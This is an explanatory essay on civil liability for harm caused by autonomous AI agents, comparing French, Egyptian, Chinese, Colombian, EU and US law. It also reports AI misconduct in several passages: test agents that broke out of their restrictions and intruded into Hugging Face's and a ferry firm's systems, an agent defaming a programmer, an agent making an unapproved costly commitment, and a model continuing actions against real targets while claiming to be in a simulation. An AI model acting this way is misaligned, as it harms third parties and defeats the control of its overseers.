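In France, Ingrid can't prove fault, because judges can't hold a group liable without proof against each member. The custody clause doesn't help, because each firm controls only its own agent and she has to show which agent did the damage. Egypt's article 169 makes several wrongdoers jointly liable, but only once she has proved that each is responsible. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, all three firms had permission to enter.

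Two rules come closer to fitting Ingrid's case. Under article 1170 of the Chinese code, if several people endanger someone's safety or property and nobody can tell which of them caused the harm, all of them are liable. The firms will say that changing a ferry booking endangers nobody. In a 1948 case in California's Supreme Court, two hunters had both carelessly fired towards a third man. He could not prove whose shot had hit his eye, so the court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. Ingrid could use the California rule only if all three firms had been careless, for example by giving their agents unlimited power to delete.

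A different problem arises if the agents cause the loss together. The agency's agent might cancel bookings that look like duplicates, the hotel's might rebook the same passengers, and the third might correct the prices each time, until the system crashes. Causation is easy to prove, because the crash would not have happened without all three. But each agent did something sensible, and it may be impossible to show that any firm was at fault. A judge might say that Ingrid should have set limits before letting all three in.

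### Treating agents like dogs

Judges have long experience with harm by animals, which also act without instructions. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School classifies AI agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly a responsible person controls them. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he compares Air Canada's chatbot to a Pomeranian, which has a clear owner and does little harm. In his scheme, military AI is a pit bull, dangerous but with a clear owner. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code is a fox, which does limited harm and has no owner. An agent that empties a stranger's crypto wallet and that nobody controls is a wolf.

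Under this scheme, OpenAI's agents were pit bulls. Weinstock does not explain in the interview what a victim must prove in each case, but the old common law of animals offers an answer. Keepers were strictly liable for harm done by wild animals, and for harm done by tame ones only if they knew the particular animal was dangerous. OpenAI knew by early July that its agents had broken out of their restrictions, so a judge who applied this rule would not require the victim to prove carelessness. The analogy is less useful for pure economic loss, which animals rarely cause.

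In France, article 1243 of the Civil Code makes an animal's owner liable for damage the animal causes even after it has strayed or escaped, and article 176 of Egypt's Civil Code is similar. Judges can't classify an AI agent as an animal, but they could adopt the principle that custody continues after an escape.

The classification has to depend on how the software is used, not on the model. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents, so the same software can be safe in an office and dangerous in a test. "No owner" may also mean that nobody has found the owner. In Weinstock's fox example, the programmer said that someone had given the agent broad freedom and did not read the attack before the agent published it. Weinstock does expect real wolves, agents with no traceable owner, eventually, because thousands of layers of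 agents could instruct each other until nobody can trace the original instruction. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse agents that don't identify an owner, as a dog collar does. That would help Ingrid more than the classification would, but judges can't set up a register of agents and their owners.

### Judging the interaction

Weinstock's categories don't settle how to divide responsibility between an agent's user and its developer. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that judges look at the agent's log, the timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals. For the step that did the harm, a judge would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether recorded steps connect that goal to the harm, and whether the agent had permission. The judge would also ask whether the agent took a high-risk action without asking the user, such as one that was irreversible or affected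 an outsider.

If the agent pursued the user's goal through a harmful step the user had not approved, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is normally not liable for the contractor's methods. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable if the system let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or confirmation. If the agent abandoned the user's goal, he compares it to an employee who leaves work to run his own errands. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. When a person follows an AI's advice, responsibility depends largely on whether the system disclosed its sources and uncertainty.

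This works well for the agent that Ingrid hired. Deleting a season's reservations is irreversible, so if the log shows no confirmation request, the provider would bear most of the blame. If the provider had kept no log, Yao would let the judge draw conclusions against it. It works less well for Kurt, who set up the agent himself and may have no log. It also doesn't show which of three agents caused the harm unless all three firms kept good records. Yao's strict liability for agents that abandon their goals would also give Ingrid little in Europe, where product liability excludes pure economic loss.

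A log is also poor evidence of why an agent acted. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the target was real, the model largely carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A judge should therefore rely on what the log shows the agent did, and be wary of the reasons the agent gives. Logs also take a lot of work to read. Anthropic's runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Hugging Face had to review more than 17,000 actions.

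In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Yao's most practical suggestion, which stays within negligence, is a list of safeguards that a careful developer should build into an agent. They include confirmation before high-risk acts, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A French, Chinese or English judge could use such a list as evidence of what reasonable care requires, without a new statute.

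## Whether courts can keep pace where codes stay the same

A judge can use a list of safeguards like Yao's only after somebody sues. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued in the nearly five months since OpenAI's agents entered its systems. How much that delay matters depends on how long courts usually take to resolve software disputes, and on what they can change once they have a case.

### From the harm to the ruling

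The table shows the time from the harm to the first ruling or verdict, and to the latest one. In Amazon's case, the count starts when Perplexity allegedly evaded Amazon's barrier.

| Dispute | Harm | First ruling | Latest ruling | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google autocomplete, Germany | May 2010 | October 2011 (17 months) | May 2013 (36 months) | The parties, though lower courts usually follow |
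| Quoine v B2C2, Singapore | April 2017 | March 2019 (23 months) | February 2020 (34 months) | Singapore's lower courts |
| Tesla Autopilot crash, Florida | April 2019 | August 2025 (75 months) | February 2026 (82 months), appeal pending | The parties |
| Moffatt v Air Canada | November 2022 | February 2024 (15 months) | The same | The parties |
| Garcia v Character Technologies, Florida | February 2024 | May 2025 (15 months) | None, apparently settled | Nobody else |
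| Clinic chatbot, Hamm | April 2025 | May 2026 (13 months) | Appeal pending | The parties, once final |
| University chatbot, Hangzhou | June 2025 | December 2025 (6 months) | The same | The parties |
| Amazon v Perplexity | August 2025 | March 2026 (7 months) | August 2026 (12 months) | Federal trial courts in the Ninth Circuit |
| Google AI Overviews, Munich | January 2026 | May 2026 (4 months) | Google said it would appeal | The parties, once final |
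| Hugging Face intrusion | July 2026 | None | None | Nobody |

Nine of the disputes have had a first ruling, after a median wait of 15 months. The Munich publishers waited only four months because they sought an injunction, which did not require them to prove carelessness or a loss. Naibel Benavides's family, who needed a jury to decide on a car's design and on damages, waited five times the median.

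These figures make courts look faster than they are, because disputes from 2025 and 2026 have rulings so far only if a court decided them quickly. The slower rulings will come later. A first ruling also rarely settles the law. The top courts needed 34 months in the Quoine case, 36 in the autocomplete case and 37 in the German case of the passenger called "not yet known". An authoritative answer therefore seems to take about three years, provided somebody pays for the appeals.

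Courts take much longer to settle some questions because no suitable case comes up. *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (Soyer and Tettenborn, 2023) dates the first reported English case that mentions a computer to 1965, but English judges did not confirm until 2007 that lying to a computer can be deceit, a wrong that traditionally required a human to believe the lie.

### The French precedent

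France's custody clause dates from 1804. The Cour de cassation turned it into a strict liability rule for moving things in 1930, and the traffic-accident statute followed in 1985. At that pace, an old code would seem a poor way to deal with a technology that changes every few months.

But courts had little reason to apply the clause to machines before machines hurt many people. The text's age did not delay Lise Jand'heur's case, which took a little under five years from the accident to the ruling, less time than Benavides's family waited for a verdict.

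The changes that needed legislation took longer. A strict liability claim was worth very little against a driver with no money and no insurance. France created a guarantee fund for the victims of unknown or insolvent drivers in 1951 and made motor insurance compulsory in 1958, 21 and 28 years after the ruling.

Court rulings can sometimes speed up legislation, but only if parliament is willing to respond. In France, the workplace accident scheme of 1898 followed the boiler ruling by 22 months, although parliament had been discussing such schemes since the 1880s. French lawyers often call the 1982 ruling on careless road victims a provocation, meaning a decision harsh enough to make parliament act, which it did within three years.

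### Why a flexible rule still moves slowly

Most people harmed by software lose too little to make suing worthwhile. Suppose Paul, who lost €4,000 worth of roses to a gardening chatbot, needs an expert who charges €8,000, which the losing side must pay. Paul gains €4,000 if he wins and loses €8,000 if he doesn't, so suing makes financial sense only if his chance of winning is above two thirds, and hardly any claim about a new technology has such good odds.

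Group claims change this calculation. If 50 people with losses like Paul's shared the €8,000 expert, they would stand to gain €200,000, and a 4% chance would be enough. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a law firm's country survey, reports that Austria allows representative actions for at least 50 consumers and the Czech Republic for at least 10. But the claims must arise from essentially similar facts, and users of a chatbot that writes a new answer for each of them have slightly different cases. These procedures also come from legislation, not from the courts.

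Settlements remove some of the cases that would have been most useful for developing the law. Garcia's case, for example, could have produced the first jury verdict on a chatbot's design. A company that faces many similar claims has good reason to settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Both sides may be content with a settlement, but the remaining rulings will tend to favour defendants, and the hard questions will stay open.

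Most of the rulings carry little weight elsewhere. Of the decisions in the table, only those from Singapore and the Ninth Circuit formally bind other courts. The Singapore decision covers deterministic programs, and the Ninth Circuit decision covers an interim order under computer-access statutes. A lawyer in Cairo or Bogotá can cite any decision in the table as an example, but a judge there can ignore it.

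### What a judge can change, and what she can't

Judges can do a good deal within a single case. They can presume fault or causation and make the defendant disprove it, as California's Supreme Court did with the two hunters in 1948. They can infer carelessness from a wrong answer that the company doesn't explain, as Rivers did with Air Canada. They can also redefine custody, as the French court did after the theft of a doctor's car.

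Courts can also borrow standards from other laws. Leduc points out that a company that breaches its duties under the EU's AI Act commits a civil fault by that breach alone, so a victim only has to prove causation and damage. Industry codes of good practice can help a judge decide what a careful provider would have done. A company that complies can still be liable, since the Cour de cassation held in 1965 that conduct can be careless even if it breaks no specific rule. A safety regulation from any ministry can therefore change what counts as fault under an old clause without an amendment to the code.

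EU law limits French judges in one respect. A victim of a defective product may sue the producer for fault instead of for the defect, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that the fault must be distinct from the safety defect. Leduc notes that no one has clearly defined such a fault.

A court can order one developer to pay one victim, but it can't require all developers to buy insurance, and it can't collect contributions for a fund that pays when the developer is bankrupt or unknown. French judges may not refuse a case, but Article 5 of the Civil Code forbids them to lay down general rules. Article 17 of Colombia's code contains a similar ban. China's top court can issue general guidance on AI disputes, but only on how judges should apply existing statutes.

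Courts can solve only part of the disclosure problem. A French judge can order a developer to hand over logs in a particular dispute, and a judge who holds missing logs against a company gives other companies a reason to keep theirs. But no single judgment can specify which records every developer must keep, for how long and in what format, and the records a victim needs must already exist when she sues.

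Judges are also cautious because a new judicial rule normally applies to the accident that led to it. The defendant therefore pays under a rule that no court had announced when he acted and that his insurer had not priced in. A statute can take effect on a fixed date, which is fairer to companies but does not help people the technology has already hurt.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed new rules on defective products in September 2022. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the EU signed the directive on 23 October 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The 50 months from proposal to deadline are longer than any dispute in the table except the Tesla case.

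For physical harm, the directive is an improvement. Suppose the pool where Nadia breathed the fumes is in the EU and the operator bought the ventilation software after the deadline. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Wolf Theiss explains that courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The firm can rebut each presumption. The directive also abolishes the €500 deduction from claims for property damage, which matters to people like Paul.

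Unforeseeable behaviour can still defeat a claim, because a producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, states may depart from this defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Someone harmed by AI behaviour that no engineer had ever seen may therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany.

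The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still doesn't compensate pure economic loss. Its preamble also states that information is not a product, so a chatbot's developer can argue that the directive doesn't cover a wrong answer. The preamble leaves national claims in contract and for fault in place, and most victims of false answers will have to rely on those.

A second proposal of September 2022, on AI liability, was meant to make fault claims easier. According to Leduc, it would have let a judge order disclosure when a high-risk AI system had caused damage, and presume fault if the defendant disobeyed. The rejected loan applicant could have used it, because the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, but Paul, with his gardening chatbot, probably could not. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Europe has therefore made proof easier for injuries and damaged property,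 but not for the losses that systems without a physical body mostly cause.

Many states will miss the deadline. In August 2026 Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. France was at an early stage, with an interministerial working group but no published bill. Wolf Theiss reports that Slovakia has since finished, making at least four. Germany and the Netherlands had bills in parliament in August and hoped to pass them in the autumn. In late November, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Romania still had only drafts, and the Czech parliament had not adopted its bill.

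A victim in a state that is late in adopting the directive can't invoke it directly against a private company. The judge must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, which again means stretching an old text. Even in states that adopt it on time, the new rules apply only to products marketed after 8 December 2026 (a correction made the date a day earlier), so Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time to clarify them. The table suggests first rulings in 2028 and top-court decisions around 2030.

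### One sentence in California

California moved much faster. BillTrack50's *CA AB316* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on 24 January 2025 and enacted on 13 October, less than nine months later. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

The core of the California statute is a single sentence, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, that bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence. It comes just after section 1714, the state's general clause, which makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's analysis (2025). A Senate amendment in September 2025 clarified that defendants keep their other defences.

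In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, who wrote AB 316, called it a simple guardrail that would last as the technology evolves. It probably will last, because it relies only on a very broad definition of how AI works. But it doesn't change much. A defendant who blamed his software would usually have lost anyway, since software is not a person. The French court went further in 1930 without any statute, when it held that a custodian remains liable even if nobody can find out why the accident happened. Under AB 316, victims no longer have to rebut the claim that the software was to blame, but they still bear the whole burden of proof.

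It is still useful as a drafting model. Egypt or Colombia could add one sentence after the fault clause, such as a presumption against a company that kept no record of what its agent did, and leave the rest of its code unchanged.

### The proposals in Congress

After a series of intrusions by AI agents, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a narrower change. By 1 October 2026, they had introduced legislation on hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute Amazon relied on. Operators would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable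 if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions.

Ingrid, whose ferry company lost its reservations to an escaped test agent, fails under the present statute because she has to prove that the developer intended the entry. The bill's part on developers would remove that requirement. She could point out that the developer knew of the agent's hacking skills, since it was testing them, and that it never checked the connection. Kurt, the hiking club's amateur, would probably not be liable as an operator under the bill because he had no idea what his agent would do.

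At a Senate hearing the day before, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws are hard to use in such cases because they require intent, a standard written for human beings. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he also praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, and then asked Congress to impose strict liability on AI developers. These positions are compatible. Judges can decide such cases with existing rules, but Ohm evidently thinks some victims who ought to win would still lose.

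The bill's prospects look uncertain. Most Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, and the White House had just obtained a voluntary safety commitment from AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* announced another proposal, the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it in the year since. In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

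A separate Senate draft would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those laws might include AB 316, depending on the draft's final wording. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

### Do the existing rules need help?

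Soyer and Tettenborn, two law professors at Swansea, seriously consider leaving the law unchanged before rejecting that option. They think negligence gives skewed results for AI because it depends on whether a person should have noticed that something was wrong, and nobody watches an autonomous system closely enough to notice. The same mistake with the same effect can therefore lead to damages if a person made it but not if an algorithm did.

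They propose strict liability for death and personal injury, a special fault rule for injuries to dignity or reputation, and the present law for all other harm. They reject the European Parliament's 2020 scheme, under which experts would have kept a list of high-risk applications, partly because nobody could know in advance what would be on it. Sorting by harm is surely easier for judges, because they know what kind of injury the claimant has suffered.

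They are less convincing on financial loss, where they see no substantial added risk from AI. They were writing in early 2023, before companies let agents work on their own records and other people's. Their complaint about unequal treatment also applies here. If a clerk carelessly writes to a bank that Salma owes eight months' rent, an English employer may have to answer for the clerk's carelessness, but if a program writes the same letter, nobody is vicariously liable and Salma has to find a human who was careless.

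Leduc would repair the existing rules first and create a new regime only if that failed. He would make defendants disclose their evidence, let judges presume fault or causation under certain conditions, and stop developers from escaping liability because a system changed itself after release. He accepts that strict liability protects victims better, but worries that it could weaken European developers against foreign competitors, and suggests that a strict regime would have to limit the kinds of loss it covers.

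Easier proof helps when something went wrong and the victim can't show it, but not when nothing went wrong. Suppose a hospital group scans 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a tumour. Careful radiologists would miss 40 of the tumours, and the best available AI system misses 20. Even if one of those 20 patients has every log and every presumption in her favour, the developer will still rebut the presumptions by proving that its system is better than any alternative.

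She would receive compensation under the Swansea proposal. At €200,000 for each missed tumour, the 20 claims would cost €4 million, or €40 a scan, which a developer could add to its price. But the radiologists who missed 40 tumours would owe nothing, because they were careful. A hospital comparing costs might keep using the radiologists and miss twice as many tumours. This seems the best objection to strict liability that applies only to AI, and it is strongest where the software replaces people who make the same mistakes more often. It is weak in the case of an agent that breaks into a ferry company's booking system, since no careful person would do that.

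### What this means for the old codes

Colombia and Egypt are better placed to keep pace than their unchanged codes suggest, because their top courts decide liability cases regularly and lower courts take note of the decisions. Under a Colombian law of 1896, three uniform Supreme Court decisions on one point of law form a "probable doctrine" that judges may follow, and since 2001 a judge who departs from it has had to explain why. The court's 1938 decisions on dangerous activities became settled law within months. Colombia's Supreme Court could do the same for AI agents with power over other people's systems. It can also correct itself easily, as it did when it changed the label on liability for dangerous activities in 2009 and changed it back a year later.

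Egypt's Court of Cassation needs to do even less. Egyptian law already presumes that custodians are at fault and doesn't let them disprove it, so one clear ruling that software can be a thing requiring special care would give most victims a workable claim. Evidence would still be a problem, because Egypt's evidence law of 1968 lets a party demand documents from an opponent only in a few situations, for example when the document belongs to both of them. Only the legislature can do much for victims who must prove fault, such as those misinformed by a harmless-looking program. It could help them through a separate statute, as it did for motor insurance.

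There seem to be few rulings on software in the Emirates, and the new code applies only from 1 June 2026. If a dispute arose that month and moved through the courts at the German or Singaporean pace, the top court would rule on how article 271 applies to software around mid-2029. That delay matters less than elsewhere, because the government can legislate by decree and the central bank already has the power to require insurance and set up funds.

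Lebanese courts have issued few rulings on custody, and the legislature cannot act quickly. Judges also stopped work for several months from August 2022 in a dispute over pay. But they have a broadly worded article to apply, and they have long read French decisions. The quickest change in Lebanese law may therefore come from a French ruling, if the Cour de cassation decides whether a program is a "thing". No such case has been reported there yet.
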